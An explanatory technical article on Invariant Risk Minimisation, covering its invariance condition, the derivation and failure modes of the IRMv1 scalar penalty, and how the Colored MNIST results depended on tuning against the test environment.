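# Invariant Risk Minimisation: its scalar penalty, how it fails, and how it compares with ordinary training outside image benchmarks

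## Training environments and the idea of an invariant predictor

Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM) trains machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they keep working on data from a new source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their premise was that a pattern that varies between hospitals, years or countries is unreliable in a new one, so a model should ignore it even if it helps on the training data. Whether IRM does this better than ordinary training is disputed. Lopez-Paz, one of its four inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for its superiority "was limited".

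The standard illustration is a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on these pictures can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Unlike the animal's shape, the background is a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the label changes with how the data were collected.

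### Risk and environments

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the true label: usually squared error for numbers, and logistic loss (also known as cross-entropy) for classes.

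Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average loss, so the model can use any correlation that lowers that average. Pooling also discards the record of where each example came from, and dataset builders often discard it even earlier. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular benchmark derived from it, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this shuffling destroys the information that separates stable patterns from accidental ones.

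Their own target is the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk, the worst risk over all environments:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and many unobserved ones. Some are purely hypothetical, such as the paper's example of a world in which someone switches off the Sun. An in-distribution test uses only fresh data from the training environments.

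Arjovsky's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, acknowledges that the hardest environment can dominate the maximum risk over environments, so two predictors that tie there get the same score even if one does worse in an easier environment. Averaging over environments instead requires a probability distribution over them, which Arjovsky thinks people can rarely write down. He writes that ERM is "essentially the best the reader can do" if the training and test environments are random draws from the same population, average performance is what matters, and nothing else is known about the data. A benchmark whose test hospitals resemble its training hospitals may be quite close to that case.

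### What makes a predictor invariant

Split the predictor into two steps. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction (IRM's inventors use the word "classifier" even when the output is a number). The whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$. In the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if one and the same $w$ is optimal in all of them:

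$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

For squared and logistic loss there is an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. With either loss, the best possible prediction from a set of features is the expected label given those features. So a shared optimal classifier exists exactly when the expected labels agree:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

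for every pair of environments $e, e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one environment in which 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and another in which 90% do. If we also assume that cows and camels are equally common, and that 20% of the camels in the first environment and 10% in the second stand on green, then a green background means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.9 in the second. A representation that keeps only the background therefore fails the invariance condition, because no single classifier using it is optimal in both environments. Keeping only the animal's shape satisfies the condition, since a cow-shaped animal is a cow with probability 1 in each.

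In regression, invariance requires only that the expected label given $\Phi(X)$ be the same across environments, so one environment may have noisier labels than another. With binary labels, the expectation determines the whole distribution, and the condition becomes the statement of conditional independence that Lopez-Paz uses: given $\Phi(X)$, the label carries no further information about the environment. The equivalence between a shared optimal $w$ and matching expected labels also assumes that $w$ can be any function. If $w$ is restricted to linear functions, a representation can have a shared optimum even though the expected labels disagree. Invariance also doesn't guarantee that a representation is useful, since one that discards the entire input is invariant whenever the average label is the same in every environment.

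### The constrained problem

IRM therefore combines invariance with a demand for accuracy:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for each } e,$$

where $e$ runs over the training environments and $v$ over all possible classifiers. In words: consider only those pairs of representation and classifier for which the classifier is the best available on that representation in each training environment taken by itself, and among those pairs choose the one with the lowest total risk. The sum on the left is plain ERM, with each environment counting equally.

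The constraint makes the problem hard because it contains a separate optimisation for each environment, which is why the literature calls the problem bi-level. To check a candidate $\Phi$, one has to find the best classifiers on top of it in each environment and see whether the environments share one. A small change to $\Phi$ may change all of these inner solutions, so if $\Phi$ is a neural network, an exact solver would have to redo the inner training at every outer step. The outer problem is also non-convex, so the solver might still end up in a poor solution. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained IRMv1 instead, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to a single scalar multiplier.

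Even an exact solution would ensure invariance only across the training environments. Arjovsky's thesis bounds the risk in unseen environments. Suppose that the distribution of the label given the features differs by at most $\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$ in total variation distance between any two environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, and that in one training environment the expected loss is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}}$ at every feature value. Then the risk in any test environment is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$, where $C$ is an upper limit on the loss. The difficulty is that $\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$ also covers environments that nobody has sampled. Extending invariance from the training environments to all environments requires further assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result of that kind for linear models and reported that they could not find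 a counterpart for nonlinear ones.

### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

The idea of testing for invariance came from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, wanted to find the causes of a target variable, and they started from a known property of causal models. Take all the direct causes of $Y$. The distribution of $Y$ given those causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables in the system, so long as nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. In the linear version,

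$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

where $\gamma^*$ has non-zero entries only for a set $S^*$ of variables. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment, while the inputs may follow any distribution whatever.

Their procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), goes through every subset of the input variables. For each subset, it regresses $Y$ on those variables and tests whether the coefficients and the residuals agree across environments. It then reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass. One of their examples predicts the activity of the gene YMR321C using data from experiments that knocked out other genes. This activity varies more in the knockout data than in the undisturbed data, so the empty subset fails. Once the regression includes the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is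 no longer significant, and the subset containing just that gene passes.

If each test in ICP wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ the reported set contains only variables in $S^*$. This holds because $S^*$ is itself one of the subsets tested. Unless ICP rejects $S^*$ by mistake, the intersection of the subsets that are not rejected must lie inside it. But ICP is conservative. With a single environment, the empty subset always satisfies the hypothesis, so ICP normally reports no causes.

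IRM keeps ICP's environments and its search for a stable relation, but drops the search over subsets of variables. One reason is computation, since $d$ variables have $2^d$ subsets, though Peters and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the search, such as capping the number of causes or screening the variables first. Arjovsky also argues in his thesis that when the assumed model is even slightly wrong, hypothesis tests on residuals will keep ICP from recovering any useful predictor. His main objection concerns images. A cow can stand anywhere in the frame, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label, and it is unclear what a causal graph between pixels would be. IRM was meant to learn its features from the raw input, without a causal graph over the inputs. It also tolerates label noise that varies between environments, which ICP in its basic form does not.

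Arjovsky and colleagues add that ICP applies only to linear models, which is a little harsh. Peters and colleagues had already noted that the faster of their two tests, which compares the residuals of one pooled fit, extends easily to nonlinear and logistic regression. The point about pixels also matters much less for loan applications or hospital records, where each column already has a meaning. When the environments are too similar to be informative, ICP tends to return an empty set, which is at least a warning, whereas IRM still returns a predictor.

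### Changed inputs and changed relations

Test data can differ from training data because the inputs have changed, or because the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Covariate shift is the name for a change in the distribution of $X$ that leaves the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ alone. IRM addresses changes in the relation. Arjovsky's thesis has a small model in which both can happen:

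$$X_1 = \mu_e + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta_e Y + \text{noise},$$

with independent standard normal noise in each equation. Here $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect. The best prediction of $Y$ from both inputs is $(X_1 + \beta_e X_2)/(1 + \beta_e^2)$. Since $\mu_e$ does not appear in that formula, changing $\mu_e$ alone produces covariate shift, and a predictor fitted in one environment remains optimal in the next.

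Changing $\beta_e$, however, can make a predictor that relies on $X_2$ fail. The thesis sets $\beta_e$ to 10 and 20 in training and considers a test environment where it is $-200$. In the first training environment, the best predictor gives $X_2$ a weight of $10/101$, or about 0.1, and has a mean squared error of about 0.01, compared with 1 for the best predictor that uses $X_1$ alone. In the test environment, where $X_2$ is roughly $-200Y$, the same predictor gives about minus twenty times the true value. The predictor $f(X) = X_1$ has an error of 1 in every environment, but more data from the training environments would not make ERM choose it, because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ better in those environments.

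The well-known cow example is a less clean case than it seems. Arjovsky concedes that shape predicts the label perfectly and background only imperfectly, so with unlimited data ERM would produce a predictor that uses shape even in a single environment, provided it contained some cows on beaches. When the input is the whole image, the problem is covariate shift, since a given picture of a cow has the same label in every country. Real networks fail on it because they have limited data and many parameters. Lopez-Paz describes the likely mechanism, in which the network learns the background rule for most images and memorises the exceptions.

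If the distribution of $Y$ given the full input is the same in every environment, the input itself is already an invariant representation. With enough data and a flexible enough model, IRM and ERM then have the same solution.

### Rival methods

Benchmarks usually compare IRM with other methods that use environment labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk among the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution to a robust objective of this kind is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. It therefore keeps a spurious feature that helps in every training environment, as $X_2$ does above. Risk extrapolation (REx) adds a penalty on the variance of the risks across environments. This pushes towards equal losses, whereas IRM requires a shared optimal classifier.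 The two criteria differ when one environment has noisier labels, because even the right predictor then has unequal risks. Feature-distribution matching, a method from domain adaptation, learns a representation $\Phi(X)$ with the same distribution in every environment, regardless of how that representation relates to the label. If one country has more cows than another, the frequency of cow shapes differs between them, and strict matching would discard cow shape even though it is the one feature worth keeping.

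## Deriving the scalar penalty on a two-variable regression

Arjovsky and colleagues derive the penalty in IRMv1 from the constraint of IRM in several steps, most of which repair a fault in the step before. A regression with two inputs is enough to follow them:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second, while $N_2$ has variance 1 in both. As in the earlier two-variable model, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect, but the rule that produces $X_2$ from $Y$ is now the same across environments. $X_2$ still correlates more strongly with $Y$ in the second environment, because $Y$ varies more there while the noise in $X_2$ has the same variance.

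Least squares gives these coefficients, depending on which inputs the regression uses:

| Inputs | First environment ($\sigma^2 = 10$) | Second environment ($\sigma^2 = 20$) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 20/21 (0.952) | 40/41 (0.976) |
| Both | 1/11 on $X_1$, 10/11 on $X_2$ | 1/21 on $X_1$, 20/21 on $X_2$ |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. The differences in the other regressions are small and hardly matter within the training environments. But the set of all environments in the example also includes one in which someone sets $X_2$ to a million. Any predictor that gives $X_2$ a non-zero weight has unbounded worst-case risk over that set, and $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only linear predictor that doesn't.

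### From a constraint to a penalty

The constraint of IRM either holds or fails. To get something they can minimise gradually, Arjovsky and colleagues add a term to the total risk:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e).$$

Here $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

An obvious choice for $D$ is to find the best classifier in each environment and take its squared distance from $w$. This fails badly even on the small example. Take the representation $\Phi = (X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, so that $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through and $c = 0$ is the invariant solution. When $c$ is tiny but not zero, least squares undoes the shrinking by giving the second feature an enormous weight. The squared distance works out as

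$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right),$$

which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. At $c = 0$ itself the second feature is gone, $w$ is optimal, and the distance drops to zero. Gradient descent, which trains a model by small downhill steps, would move away from the invariant solution. The distance even shrinks as $c$ grows and the representation carries more of $X_2$. (The paper has it going to zero. With these variances the limit is 0.83 in the first environment, but the slope is wrong either way.) Heavy regularisation of the least-squares step doesn't cure the problem.

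The trouble comes from a matrix inversion. The best linear classifier solves the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and solving them means inverting the matrix on the left, which is nearly singular when $c$ is small. The alternative is to leave the equations unsolved and measure by how much $w$ violates them:

$$D_{\mathrm{lin}} = \big\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\big\|^2.$$

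In the example this equals $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second. Both are smooth and have their minimum at $c = 0$.

Halving every feature and doubling the classifier leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ to a quarter. By repeating this, an optimiser can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$ prevents this. In principle, fixing $w$ loses no generality, since an invertible change of the features can turn any non-zero linear classifier into any other. Training then searches for a representation on which the fixed $w$ is the best classifier in every environment.

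### Why a single scalar is enough for linear predictors

If $w$ can be any non-zero vector, it can be $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. All features but the first then drop out, and it seems odd that so little could test for invariance. Theorem 4 of the paper shows that for linear predictors it is enough. Write the whole predictor as one weight vector $v = \Phi^\top w$, and let each risk $R^e$ be convex and differentiable in $v$. Then $v$ splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal on it in every environment if and only if

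$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

If $w$ minimises the risk on top of $\Phi$, then the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so $\Phi\,\nabla R^e(v) = 0$, and multiplying by $w^\top$ gives the condition. Conversely, suppose that $v$ is perpendicular to the risk gradient of every environment. Then there is a $\Phi$ that keeps the direction $v$ and removes all the gradient directions. Adjusting the classifier on top of that $\Phi$ doesn't change any environment's risk to first order, and since the risks are convex, the classifier is optimal in each environment.

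The product $v^\top \nabla R^e(v)$ is also the derivative of $R^e(w \cdot v)$ with respect to a single number $w$, taken at $w = 1$. So the test is whether an environment's risk would fall if one multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1. Squaring that derivative gives the scalar penalty, and the full objective, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2.$$

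$\Phi$ is now the entire predictor, and the classifier is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The formula no longer depends on least squares, so it applies to other losses too. With logistic loss and labels 0 and 1, for instance, the derivative is $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)(p(X) - Y)]$, where $\Phi(X)$ is the model's raw score and $p(X)$ is the probability computed from it. A positive value means the scores in that environment are too extreme. If a model has several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them. But Theorem 4 covers only linear predictors, so its guarantee does not extend to a neural network used as $\Phi$.

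### The penalty in numbers

Let the predictor be $aX_1 + bX_2$ and the loss half the squared error. The derivative in an environment with variance $\sigma^2$ is then

$$g_e = b^2 - \sigma^2 q, \qquad q = (a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b).$$

$g_e$ is zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $b$ and $q$ are both zero, which leaves $a = 1$ or $a = 0$. The scalar penalty is therefore zero for exactly two predictors here, the causal predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ and the null predictor, which outputs zero for every input, so the objective distinguishes them only through the risk term.

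The table below compares them with ERM and with the predictors that minimise IRMv1 at three penalty weights, assuming unlimited data. Risks and penalties are sums over the two training environments. The last column gives the risk in a new, much less noisy environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$.

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Risk | Penalty | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (pooled least squares) | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
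| IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.97 | 0.14 | 11.2 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 1.00 | 0.03 | 14.0 | 0.0000002 | 0.0052 |
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.010 |

ERM relies almost entirely on $X_2$, and in the quiet environment its risk is 88 times that of the causal predictor. Predicting zero would have lower risk there. IRMv1 moves towards the causal predictor, but gets close only when $\lambda$ is very large.

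The reason is that the penalty is extremely flat around the causal predictor. For a given $b$, choosing $a$ so that $q = 0.06b^2$ leaves derivatives of $0.4b^2$ and $-0.2b^2$ in the two environments. Their squares sum to $0.2b^4$, the smallest penalty possible for that $b$. The total risk falls by about 30 per unit of $b$ when $b$ is small. Balancing this fall against the weighted penalty gives $b \approx (37.5/\lambda)^{1/3}$, so halving the weight on $X_2$ requires a penalty weight roughly eight times as large. At $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, setting $X_2$ to a million would still shift every prediction by about 33,000.

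With squared loss, the predictors that satisfy one environment's condition form an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$ (an ellipsoid if there are more inputs). In this example the two ellipses touch at the causal predictor without crossing, so an optimiser can move some way along both with little increase in the penalty. They touch because, within each environment, $X_1$ has the same variance as the noise in $Y$. If only the noise in $Y$ changed between environments, the ellipses would cross, the penalty would grow as $b^2$, and $b$ would shrink in proportion to $1/\lambda$. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore depends on how the environments differ, which is hard to know beforehand.

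Arjovsky and colleagues state that in the linear case the solutions approach those of IRM as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, and the numbers in this example are consistent with that. At any finite $\lambda$, however, the causal predictor is not the minimum here. The penalty has zero slope at that predictor but the risk does not, so putting some weight on $X_2$ always lowers the objective. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) goes further, concluding that IRMv1 "does not reliably achieve the intended invariance" and tends to overfit by relying on spurious features.

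Published values of $\lambda$ also depend on conventions such as how the loss is scaled. Dropping the factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ from the squared error doubles the risk and quadruples the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty twice as much weight relative to the risk.

### Training on minibatches

Neural networks train on minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. If $\hat g$ is the derivative estimated from one minibatch, the average of $\hat g^2$ is $g^2$ plus the variance of $\hat g$. To remove the variance term, Arjovsky and colleagues draw two independent minibatches from the same environment and multiply their derivatives. Because the errors are independent, the average of the product is exactly $g^2$.

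```
repeat for each training step:
    risk = 0, penalty = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw independent minibatches A and B from e
        gA = derivative of mean loss(w * f(x), y) over A, at w = 1
        gB = derivative of mean loss(w * f(x), y) over B, at w = 1
        risk    = risk + mean loss(f(x), y) over A and B
        penalty = penalty + gA * gB
    change the weights of f by one gradient step
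        on risk + lambda * penalty
```

The last step differentiates `gA` and `gB` with respect to the network's weights, so the software must compute second derivatives. Unlike a true squared gradient, the product of `gA` and `gB` can be negative in a single step.

Without the correction, the estimated penalty would rank the two predictors in the two-variable example the wrong way round. With minibatches of 100 examples, squaring a single estimate of the derivative would give the causal predictor an average penalty of 5, although its true penalty is 0. The ERM predictor would average only about 0.7, because its smaller errors make its derivative vary less from batch to batch.

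The short program in the paper's appendix follows this scheme, shuffling each environment's data and using the even and odd positions as the two samples. It multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 100,000. So weights of the size in the table above are not unusual.

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the example, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ have ten dimensions each. They ran eight variants, which differed in whether a hidden variable influenced all the others, whether a rotation scrambled the inputs, and which noise changed between environments. They used three training environments, with 1,000 samples, and chose $\lambda$ using one of the three. IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight variants, and in most its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP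 mostly identified no causes, so it kept the weights on the effects small but got those on the causes wrong. The data came from linear equations with an invariant solution built in, so these results are good evidence that the derivation works where its assumptions hold.

### What a zero penalty does not guarantee

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives several cautions about the derivation, one of which is that the objective is non-convex even for linear predictors, so the result depends on where training starts. In the two-variable example at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the best minimum has a value of about 12. Two other local minima near the null predictor have values just under 30, and a run that starts near one of them can stay there.

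A derivative of zero shows only that rescaling the predictions wouldn't improve them in any environment. Some other function of them still might, and that function may differ between environments. For example, the null predictor has a scalar penalty of zero because any multiple of zero is zero, but it is not invariant when the average label differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to eliminate such cases, but they left open whether the two terms together would rule out all other non-invariant predictors. Later work constructed some that the terms don't rule out, using only two binary features.

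Arjovsky explains in his thesis that a zero gradient identifies the best classifier only if the risk is convex in the classifier. The risk is convex for a linear classifier with squared or logistic loss, but generally not for nonlinear classifiers. A zero gradient may then mark a saddle point, where the risk still falls in some directions. He calls the design of a penalty for nonlinear classifiers "a completely open research problem".

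Each environment contributes a single equation, so a linear model with many more weights than environments has a surface of predictors with zero penalty. A separate theorem deals with how many environments are needed. A model that is too simple, on the other hand, may have no useful invariant predictor. If $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is normally distributed around zero, the null predictor is the only invariant linear rule, although $X$ determines $Y$ completely. For low-capacity models, the paper recommends letting cross-validation reduce $\lambda$ and falling back on ERM.

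### The penalty as total variation

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) later reinterpreted the scalar penalty as a form of total variation, which measures how much a function changes by adding up the size of its gradient over its whole domain. Engineers minimise total variation to remove noise from images. IRMv1 adds up squared gradients of the risk over environments, which matches an older form of total variation known as the L2 form. The L1 form adds up absolute gradients and, unlike the L2 form, preserves sharp edges.

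To make the match exact, they let the classifier vary again and treat it as a function of the environment. They also assume that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier and that the feature extractor $\Phi$ is uncorrelated with it. They justify this by taking $\Phi$ to be the invariant feature extractor one intends to learn. This assumes the property that training is supposed to produce, so the theorem is a rather weak explanation of why IRM works.

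The reading suggests a different penalty, the square of the average absolute gradient over the environments. If the derivatives in two environments are 1 and 0, the average squared gradient is 0.5 but the new penalty is 0.25, so one deviant environment counts for less. Absolute values have a kink at zero, so Lai and Wang train with subgradients, a standard substitute for gradients at such points, which they say adds no computational complexity. They hope the risk will be nearly constant across blocks of environments. On the two-variable example, the new penalty wouldn't help with the slow approach to the causal predictor, because its lowest attainable value still grows as $b^4$, with a coefficient of about 0.06, compared with 0.1 for the average squared gradient.

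Lai and Wang also prove that their objective is equivalent to minimising the worst-case risk only if $\lambda$ changes with $\Phi$. Even then, their result requires the training environments to cover every environment that can occur at test time, which removes most of the difficulty of generalising to unseen environments.

Their paper proves that a suitable variable weight exists but gives no way to compute it. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) supply one in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*. A second neural network takes the parameters of $\Phi$ as input and outputs $\lambda$. It is trained to raise the weighted penalty, while $\Phi$ is trained to lower the total objective. The convergence theorem prescribes steps that shrink so fast that their total length is finite, so the parameters must converge whether or not the limit solves the problem.

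Their experiments separate the effect of the L1 penalty from that of the learned weight. The table gives the mean over test environments, averaged over ten runs. Results are accuracy in per cent for the first four datasets and squared error, where lower is better, for house prices.

| Dataset | IRM | L1 penalty | Squared penalty, learned $\lambda$ | L1 penalty, learned $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
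| Simulated data | 86.70 | 87.13 | 89.04 | 89.44 |
| CelebA (smiles in photographs of celebrities) | 76.30 | 77.51 | 77.86 | 79.45 |
| Landcover (satellite time series) | 64.72 | 64.22 | 67.05 | 66.72 |
| Adult (income from US census data) | 82.57 | 82.98 | 83.69 | 84.35 |
| House prices | 0.459 | 0.401 | 0.355 | 0.338 |

On its own, the L1 penalty changes accuracy by $-0.5$ to $+1.2$ points, which is within the spread between runs (standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.6 points). Learning $\lambda$ while keeping the original squared penalty raises accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points. So most of the improvement seems to come from adjusting the penalty weight during training, and the L1 penalty adds little.

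Wang and colleagues don't include ERM in these comparisons, but Lai and Wang do. In their house-price test, they trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones. ERM had a squared error of 0.441, IRM 0.817 and the L1 version of IRM 0.442, so the L1 penalty roughly halved IRM's error but only matched ordinary training. On CelebA, where the experimenters deliberately tied smiling to gender, ERM reached only 64.0% and IRM 82.5%. IRM's results are also not very stable. Its house-price error is 0.817 in Lai and Wang's paper and 0.459 in Wang and colleagues' paper, although both describe the same split of the data.

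## The original success on Colored MNIST and how it was tuned

Besides their linear regressions, Arjovsky and colleagues ran one experiment with a neural network, which their theorems about linear models do not cover. They used Colored MNIST, an artificial version of the digit benchmark MNIST in which the colour of the image is a spurious feature. IRMv1 beat ERM by about 50 percentage points. How much that result proves depends on how they chose the training settings. The same is true of every later comparison of the two methods.

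### Construction of the dataset

The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 (label 0) and 5 to 9 (label 1). The experimenters first flip each label with probability 0.25. They then colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colours in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment.

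More data would not fix ERM here as it would in the cow example, because the label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape in both training environments. A red 3, for example, has a shape that points to label 0 and a colour that points to label 1. If the two classes are equally common, its label is 1 with probability 0.57 in the first training environment, 0.75 in the second and 0.04 in the test environment. The relation between the whole image and the label changes across environments, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

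Success on Colored MNIST does not show that IRM's idea of invariance is the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of features within each class could in principle work equally well, because all three environments have the same mix of digits and the same label frequencies. A method that did this would fail if the mix of digits changed.

### The 2019 results

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three rows are averages over ten runs, and the last two follow from the construction.

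| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Colour alone | 85 | 10 |

ERM does far worse than guessing in the test environment because it relies mainly on colour. Its training accuracy is a little above 85%, the most that any rule based on colour and digit class can reach, so the network had probably memorised some of the noisy labels.

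Compared with ordinary training, IRMv1 is about 17 points less accurate on the training data and about 50 points more accurate on the test data. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the greyscale network, which receives no colour information, as only slightly better than IRMv1. Its test accuracy is 6 points higher, and it also varies less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points against 2.5 for IRMv1. A network that ignored colour would be about equally accurate in training and test, so IRMv1's drop from 70.8% to 66.9% suggests that it still relies somewhat on colour.

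The paper also checks invariance directly by plotting how often the label is 1 at each value of the network's output. For an invariant predictor, the curves from the three environments coincide. IRMv1's curves are closer together than ERM's but separate at extreme outputs, which the paper attributes to the small number of examples there. Some of the curves also have shapes that no linear classifier can express, so a penalty for nonlinear classifiers might do better.

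### The training schedule

A large penalty weight from the first step tends to leave the network stuck near the null predictor, so the training code begins with a phase that is close to ERM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, list the settings in an appendix. The network has two hidden layers of equal width and takes images of 14 by 14 pixels with a red and a green channel. Training lasts 501 steps, each using all the training data, and a random search draws the remaining settings from these ranges:

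| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Width of the hidden layers | 64 to 511 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Weight of the penalty on large network weights | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Steps with $\lambda = 1$ | 50 to 250 |
| $\lambda$ for the remaining steps | 100 to 1,000,000 |

A simplified version of the task shows why $\lambda = 1$ is nearly ERM. Suppose the data are unlimited and the network recognises every digit. With logistic loss, the ERM predictor has a total risk of 0.71 over the two training environments and a scalar penalty of about 0.007. The predictor that uses only the digit has a risk of 1.12 and no penalty. The digit-only predictor has a lower objective value than the ERM predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 60.

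The null predictor has a risk of 1.39 and no penalty. A network that starts near it and gradually becomes more confident about the digit incurs penalties of up to 0.008 along the way, because its scores are still too close to zero. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, this adds up to about 80 to the objective, while the full improvement in risk lowers it by only 0.26. Gradient descent is unlikely to cross such a barrier, and the ERM phase lets the network get past it before $\lambda$ rises. The length of that phase also matters, especially in larger networks.

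Others had trouble reproducing the training without the original code. The author of *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version on GitHub, asked readers for settings that would make it stable. On finding the original code, the author noticed that it does not raise the penalty gradually but jumps straight to the high value, and concluded that the important thing is to start as ERM. (That page has the weight starting at 0, where Kamath and colleagues give 1. The difference hardly matters when the later value is at least 100.)

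### Choosing settings with the test environment in view

The usual way to choose these settings is to hold back part of the training data, try several settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the held-back part. On Colored MNIST this would favour networks that use colour, because the held-back data come from the training environments, where colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit only 75%. It would therefore tend to select a penalty too weak to have any effect.

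Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose settings instead. According to Kamath and colleagues, they trained IRMv1 networks with random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the three environments, including the test environment, was highest. A network that relies on colour scores badly under this rule because its test accuracy is low. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues conclude that this "significantly advantages IRMv1 over ERM".

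Someone who wants a model for a new hospital normally has no labelled records from that hospital, and if they did, they could add them to the training data. So the 66.9% shows that IRMv1 can produce a network that mostly ignores colour, but not that a user could have identified that network without seeing the test environment. The standard deviation over ten runs doesn't address this problem, because it measures how much the results vary once the settings are fixed.

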